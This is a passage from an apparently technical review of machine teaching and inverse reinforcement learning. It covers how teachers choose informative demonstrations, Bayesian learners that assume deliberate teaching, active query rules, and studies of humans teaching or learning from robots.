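| Shows random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
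| Tests the learner from random starts | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Chooses the test, but treats old and new behaviour alike | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Chooses the test and favours recent behaviour | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing good tests helped most at the beginning, when it cut the rounds needed from 13 to 8. By the last threshold, it saved only three rounds out of 49. The third teacher did worse than random teaching, which shows that a bad model of the learner can be worse than none. This teacher assumed that all the learner's trajectories came from one fixed policy, although the learner had changed after every demonstration.

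A teacher's model of the learner can also become outdated because someone else has been teaching. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated four teachers who took turns, with two rounds each. Each teacher taught by comparing pairs of trajectories and knew only what it had taught the learner, not what the others had. In simulated tasks with 10 to 30 features, the number of comparisons needed grew in proportion to the number of features.

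The teachers needed about 0.8 comparisons per feature when they had perfect knowledge of the learner, or 16 for a task with 20 features. Without that knowledge, they needed about 1.1 per feature, or about 0.95 if the learner began each turn with a comparison chosen to correct the new teacher's beliefs about what the learner knew. A learner that chose all the comparisons itself needed about 1.6 per feature, so even a poorly informed teacher helped.

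### A learner that expects good teaching

So far only the teacher has reasoned about the learner, but a learner can also reason about the teacher. For example, if a teacher who wanted to show that grey cells are terrible would have started the demonstration somewhere else, the choice of start is evidence about the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores this evidence.

Brown and Niekum's learner uses it. Their algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), gives a reward R and demonstrations D the likelihood

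P(D | R) ∝ e^(−λ·gap(D, R)) × the product of P(a | s, R) over the demonstrated pairs.

The product is the usual Bayesian likelihood. The first factor is high if the demonstrations are about as informative as a good teacher's. λ represents the learner's confidence that the teacher chose the demonstrations deliberately, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

To calculate the gap, the learner imagines that R is the true reward.

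1. It finds the optimal policy for R and the policy's behavioural equivalence class (BEC).
2. It runs the set-cover method for this policy and keeps the first m trajectories, where m is the number of trajectories in D.
3. It matches the constraint normals from D with those of the BEC. Each match scores 1 minus the angle between the two normals divided by 180°. The total divided by the number of constraints in the BEC is the score for D.
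4. It scores the m set-cover trajectories in the same way. The gap is the absolute difference between the two scores.

On the six-cell grid, suppose the learner sees one trajectory from the bottom right, which implies w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0. Under the reward (−1, −4), the set-cover method would have shown the trajectory from the top right, which reveals the whole BEC. Without redundant constraints, that trajectory scores 1. The trajectory from the bottom right matches the constraint w0 ≤ 0 exactly, but the normal of its other constraint is 23.5° away from the correct one. Its score is (1 + 0.869)/2 = 0.935, so the gap is 0.065.

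This gap multiplies the likelihood by 0.94 when λ = 1, which hardly matters, but by 0.0015 when λ = 100. The penalty may not apply to rewards under which the agent would cross the grey cell from the top right, because the set-cover method might then have started with the trajectory from the bottom right. The learner therefore concludes that the grey cell is probably not bad enough to justify the long detour.

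This is useful information if the teacher was choosing carefully. But if the teacher started at the bottom right by chance and the true reward is (−1, −4), the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward, while an ordinary Bayesian learner would have stayed uncertain.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the idea with a chain of orange, white and black states, in which the agent has two actions. Several policies fit the single trajectory the learner sees, and the ordinary likelihood is the same for all of them. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good and both as better than white. If black were always better than the other two, a good teacher would have started at the left end and moved all the way to the right.

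They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated ball-sorting task, in which a demonstration moves a ball across a table into one of four corner bins. The reward had five features, one for each bin and one for the table. The appendix gives 36 possible starting positions for the ball, but the main text gives 25. For 50 random rewards, they used the set-cover method to choose trajectories, then showed these one by one to BIO-IRL and to an ordinary Bayesian learner. With λ = 100, BIO-IRL learned more efficiently from the same demonstrations.

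This is the most favourable test possible, because the teacher used exactly the algorithm the learner expected. A different good teacher might choose other demonstrations, and the absolute difference in the gap penalizes demonstrations that are either more or less informative than expected. The advantage should also disappear once a lesson is complete, because all the rewards that still fit then lead to the same policy. They therefore have the same gap, and the extra factor no longer favours any of them.

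A learner could instead assume that the teacher favors clearer trajectories but does not always choose the clearest one. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which Ho and colleagues first published in 2016, the teacher picks a trajectory with a probability proportional to P(R | trajectory)^α, where P(R | trajectory) is the probability an ordinary observer would assign to reward R after seeing the trajectory. A larger α makes the teacher more likely to choose the clearest trajectory. With this assumption, the learner would not need to run the set-cover method for every reward it considers.

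Recognizing that a person is teaching can matter even when no action rules anything out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the first shape, but the second shape allows either the side or the top. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises this to at most

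2b/(1 + b),

even if the person never makes mistakes. With b = 0.2, the result is 0.33, so the robot still expects the second shape and builds it. If b is below one third, the person has no move that would prevent this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of tasks, a robot can identify the goal from a single action if it assumes that the person chose the action to inform it.

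They acknowledge the objection that such a robot may be more sensitive to errors in its assumptions, particularly about whether the person means to teach. They reply that the robot at least responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome.

### A yardstick for learners that ask questions

An active learner doesn't know the true reward, so it cannot use the set-cover method to choose its questions. But a researcher who knows the reward can run the method and compare the learner's questions with the method's choices, as Brown and Niekum did.

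One experiment compared three ways of choosing questions against random questions and the set-cover sequence, using 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. Each question was a start state, and the answer was an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. After each answer, the learner chose the most probable reward, and its policy loss was measured.

- **Maximum entropy** asks about the state where the learner is least certain which action the expert would take.
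- **Maximum information gain** asks for the trajectory that the learner expects to change its beliefs most.
- **Maximum value-at-risk** asks about the state where the 95th percentile of the learner's possible policy loss is highest.

All three did about equally well at first. Later, maximum entropy did no better than random questions, while the other two did better. Maximum value-at-risk came close to the set-cover sequence, and Brown and Niekum conclude that its questions approximate the most informative ones well.

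They describe the set-cover sequence both as a lower bound on the number of questions and as an approximation to the best ones. Only the second is accurate, because the greedy method can use more demonstrations than necessary. A trajectory of 20 steps with three rejected actions per step reveals up to 60 constraints, so the greedy lesson could be up to H(60), or 4.7, times as long as the shortest one. A greedy lesson of ten trajectories would therefore guarantee only that at least three are needed.

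The order is also not optimal, because the method counts constraints instead of measuring policy loss. Another sequence could have a lower loss after the third question, even if it took longer to cover the whole BEC. An active learner could therefore beat this benchmark, especially if it guesses well.

On average, however, a learner that chooses its own questions should need more questions than a well-informed teacher would. Mirenzi and Admoni explain why by measuring information in bits, where halving the set of possible rewards gives one bit. Suppose a comparison divides the possible rewards into a quarter and three quarters. If the true reward is in the smaller part, the answer gives two bits. Otherwise, it gives only 0.42. A learner that does not know which part contains the true reward can expect 0.81 bits, and no yes-or-no question gives more than one on average. A teacher who knows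 that the true reward is in the smaller part can pick this comparison and give two bits every time.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) identify weaknesses in two of the rules that Brown and Niekum tested. The maximum entropy rule may query a state where the learner already knows the best action but not how often a fallible expert would take it. The maximum value-at-risk rule may query a start state whose high loss comes from a mistake much later in the trajectory, where a query would be more useful.

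A later rule, which adds up the entropy along a whole trajectory, can fail completely. One grid has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choice is as unpredictable as possible, and the learner queries the jail repeatedly without learning anything.

Their own rule is to request the trajectory that should reveal most about where the learner's current policy is wrong. For every state and action, the learner tracks whether its own choice is at least as good as that action, slightly worse, or worse by at least ε(1 − γ). If its choice is not worse by that much in any state, the total loss stays below ε, because ε(1 − γ)·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations the learner needs to reach this level with high probability, even if the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

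*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also chooses whole trajectories, but by how much they are expected to reveal about the reward. This can lead to different questions than aiming to improve the policy. Once a learner knows which action is best in a state, finding out exactly how much better it is would reveal more about the reward without improving the policy.

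## People as teachers and as learners

The teachers and learners discussed so far have been computer programs. A human teacher cannot compute thousands of half-space constraints, so they can use the volume and set-cover methods only as a guide to what to show. If the learner is human, a program can still choose the demonstrations, but the person may not draw the conclusions the program predicts.

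### Advice for human teachers

Cakmak and Lopes turned the intuition behind the volume method into written advice and tested it on 80 people, using their four navigation tasks. The participants, recruited online, had to teach a robot to cross the terrain of a foreign planet. When they clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal route from there, which they could submit as a demonstration. They could therefore choose a poor starting point but could not demonstrate a wrong action. Each received $0.25, and whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4.

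Half the participants were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half were also told that an informative path should show the robot every type of terrain and what to do when several routes are viable. A path is more informative if the alternatives near its start are also good than if they are obviously bad. This advice was the same for all four tasks.

Ten people taught each task with the advice and ten without it. Cakmak and Lopes scored their demonstrations by the share of the box of reward weights still consistent with them.

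| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Volume left, unguided | Volume left, guided | Volume left by the algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.06 |

17 of the 40 guided participants taught optimally, compared with 5 of the 40 unguided ones. If the advice made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

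The results for individual tasks are less certain. The paper's text reports a significant difference in volume only for Task 3, but the table gives p < 0.05 only for Task 2. Recalculating the tests from the printed averages and standard deviations also gives the clearest difference for Task 2, with Tasks 3 and 4 borderline. The table also has at least one error, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for the guided group in Task 1, which is impossible if four of the ten people left 16% and the average was 31%.

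In Task 2, the advice seems to have worked either completely or hardly at all. Four guided participants found the best trajectory, which leaves almost nothing, so the other six must have left about 50% on average, as much as a single constraint leaves. Without the advice, the average was 54%, so at least one person's demonstration must have ruled out nothing.

Some participants assumed that the longest path would be the most informative. Others started very close to the goal, tried to involve obstacles, or gave too few demonstrations in Tasks 3 and 4. A few unguided participants discovered the right idea themselves, including one who tried to involve as many crossroads as possible.

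The study did not measure the policy loss of a learner trained on these demonstrations. It also gave the unguided group no other text of similar length, so part of the improvement may have come from spending longer thinking about the task.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, give people simple rules instead of a greedy algorithm, because following the algorithm would require a person to simulate the learner and rank every possible example. In classification, a simpler rule is to show examples close to the boundary between two categories, much like starting a route where two options are nearly equal. They found that guidance improved human teaching in all three problem domains they studied.

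### Showing a task instead of just doing it

People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from it. In one experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some dangerous. One group only earned points, while the other also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then have to apply the lessons to a different grid.

The people showing the task visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went back and forth between them. They revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also learned the true reward better from the showing group, even though it did not model them as teachers.

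Cakmak and Lopes' participants could not have taught this way, because the program drew only optimal routes. Such loops could also mislead a learner that strictly enforces half-space constraints. If future rewards are discounted, returning to a safe tile worth nothing is a mistake under the true reward because it delays the reward at the goal, so the resulting constraint would rule out the true weights. The algorithm in the experiment avoided this problem because it treats behaviour as partly random.

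In newer studies, the robot guides the teacher. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm explains which features the demonstrations have left unclear, and the study compares this with letting people watch the arm act. The study measures the true reward of the behaviour learned from people's demonstrations, which is closer to policy loss than volume is. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people first teach with a robot's guidance and then choose ten demonstrations without it. This can test whether they become better teachers and whether the skill carries over to a similar task.

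### When the robot teaches the person

A person who works with a robot needs to predict what it will do. If the robot has access to its own reward function, it can choose demonstrations that reveal this function to the person, using the same constraints as before.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) doubted that people would enforce these constraints exactly, because people often cannot tell an optimal trajectory from an almost optimal one. Huang and colleagues therefore also chose demonstrations for imagined learners who keep a reward if it predicts roughly the right behaviour, or who only consider it less likely as its prediction gets worse.

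They tested these models by teaching people how a self-driving car behaves. One approximate model taught people significantly better than the exact one, but the others did about as well as the exact one. So loosening the constraints is not enough, and the teacher also has to know which differences people notice. The best lessons also covered every type of manoeuvre, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind it.

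People may also not infer a reward at all. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared demonstrations chosen by the set-cover method with ones chosen for a learner that copies what the agent did in similar states. In simulations, demonstrations usually worked best when they matched the way the learner reasoned. A study with 147 people found that they reason differently in different contexts, and that matching demonstrations to their reasoning sometimes helps. For a person who copies, a demonstration that the set-cover method leaves out as redundant may be the only useful example for a particular situation.

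### Making informative demonstrations easier to understand

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, adapts the set-cover method to human learners. Suppose the robot in its delivery task takes ten actions to deliver a package, including two extra ones to avoid mud. If each action has a reward of −1, the reward for the delivery must be at least 10, and the reward for crossing the mud must be at most −2.

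The most informative demonstrations tend to be close decisions that involve several features at once. Lee, Admoni and Simmons expected people to find these hard to understand without preparation, so they made two changes.

The first is gradual ordering, in which the program sorts all possible demonstrations into six groups by the size of the region of weights they leave possible, then takes examples from every second group. The lesson starts with the least informative examples and ends with the ones chosen by set cover.

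The second is visual simplicity. Among similarly informative demonstrations, the program prefers those that look like the previous one and have little clutter. If the only difference is one extra patch of mud and the robot takes a different route, the person can see that the mud caused the change. Mud far from the route could suggest a false explanation.

The paper reports two online experiments with 162 people in total. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. They watched demonstrations in three small grid tasks, then predicted the robot's best route in new layouts.

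The first experiment, with 54 people, varied how informative the demonstrations were. People gave the optimal answer 61% of the time after the set-cover demonstrations, 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative ones. These differences were not significant, and with only 18 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But participants also rated the set-cover demonstrations as the least informative, the opposite of what the constraints imply.

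The second experiment, with 108 people, varied the order and the visual design of the demonstrations. Ordering them from easy to hard did no better than the reverse. On the hardest tests, people gave optimal answers 46% of the time after seeing only highly informative demonstrations, compared with 34% after the easy-to-hard lesson. Simple, similar layouts also raised the share of optimal answers on these tests, from 31% to 45%, although people found these lessons more puzzling.

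The order of demonstrations makes no difference to a learner that enforces half-spaces, so the similar results for the two orders fit that model. But the scores were lower than the model predicts. Every lesson in the second experiment contained the set-cover demonstrations, which should have been enough to answer almost every test correctly, yet no group averaged more than 50% on the hardest tests.

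The constraints predicted much better which tests people would find difficult. Across both experiments, people answered 89% of the tests optimally when many different weights would lead to the correct route, but only 36% when few would. People seem to learn the reward roughly, which is enough unless the decision is close.

### The alternatives people have in mind

The constraints may also be based on the wrong alternatives to the robot's route. They are usually calculated from routes in which the robot takes one different action and then returns to its own policy. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people instead imagine a complete route that would make sense under a different reward.

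Suppose a person has seen the robot take two extra actions to avoid mud. In the next layout, avoiding the mud would take four extra actions, so the robot goes straight through. The person probably expected the full detour and now learns that mud is not bad enough to justify four extra actions. The usual calculation might instead use a route that steps away from the mud and then goes through it anyway, which no one would expect.

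Their program therefore samples weights that the person might believe, finds the best route under each, and turns the differences between these routes and the robot's into constraints. It then picks the demonstration that most shrinks the region of weights the person might still believe. This is essentially the volume method's greedy rule with different constraints.

Lee and colleagues compared this approach with the usual constraints in a study of 216 people. All the lessons left regions of the same size, so they should have been equally informative overall. The new lessons raised the share of optimal answers on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The overall difference was not significant, and people found the new lessons more demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

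### Checking what the person has learned

Both of these methods assume that the person learns what each demonstration is meant to teach. If the person then gives a wrong answer, a strict half-space model can be left with no weights that satisfy all its constraints. For example, the demonstration may show that the penalty for mud is at least that of two actions, while the answer implies that the person thinks it is smaller.

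Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use soft constraints. The program keeps many possible beliefs, called particles, and gives each a probability. A new constraint treats all beliefs on its permitted side equally, but makes those on the other side exponentially less likely the farther they are from the boundary. A wrong answer can then shift the probabilities back.

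The program tests the person after each group of related demonstrations. If the person answers wrong, the program shows the correct route, gives another demonstration and tests them again. If they are still wrong, it keeps testing and correcting them until they succeed.

In a study of 206 people, this reduced the reward lost through wrong predictions by 43% compared with a fixed lesson, from 0.42 to 0.24. Both versions had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks, in which the robot can pick up a skateboard to lose less reward as it moves.

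A third group received tests and corrections but no further help after a mistake. Its average loss was 0.29, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The study therefore supports the approach as a whole, but does not show how much the soft constraints contributed. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the groups, so a teacher cannot rely on asking people whether they have understood.

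Another option is to let people ask about situations they are unsure of. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, found that people learned more from combining such questions with examples chosen by a program than from the examples alone.

### Learning from the robot's mistakes

Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025, online August 2026), tests the use of erroneous examples, a technique from mathematics teaching. One group of participants saw the robot take a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. A second group predicted the route and explained their reasoning, while a control group only predicted it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in Lee, Simmons and Admoni's earlier data.

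All three groups saw the same demonstrations. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The thesis's abstract states that the two new techniques improved retention, but the data support none of its six hypotheses. The average number of correct answers rose in the two experimental groups and fell in the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59). Only 8 to 12 people per group took the later test, and Narayan estimates a study would need at least 20 per group, perhaps 40.

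The explanations give more direct evidence about how people reason. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs, while only 2 mostly copied earlier demonstrations. One person wrote that a detour to a green tile was too long to be worthwhile, a comparison of the kind a half-space constraint represents. Those who mostly discussed costs and trade-offs generally made better predictions than the others, although the groups were very small. The instructions may have encouraged this reasoning, because participants knew in advance which features affected the reward.

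These findings suggest that people often make the same kind of comparisons as a half-space learner, but imprecisely. Much of the evidence comes from closely related studies. Admoni co-wrote or supervised the four studies that teach people with these constraints and test them on new layouts, and all four include the skateboard task.

Their tasks also have only three features, so it is unclear whether people could use lessons that involve many more. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites research suggesting that people can reason about only four or so variables at once, and proposes teaching them a simpler approximation of a complex policy.
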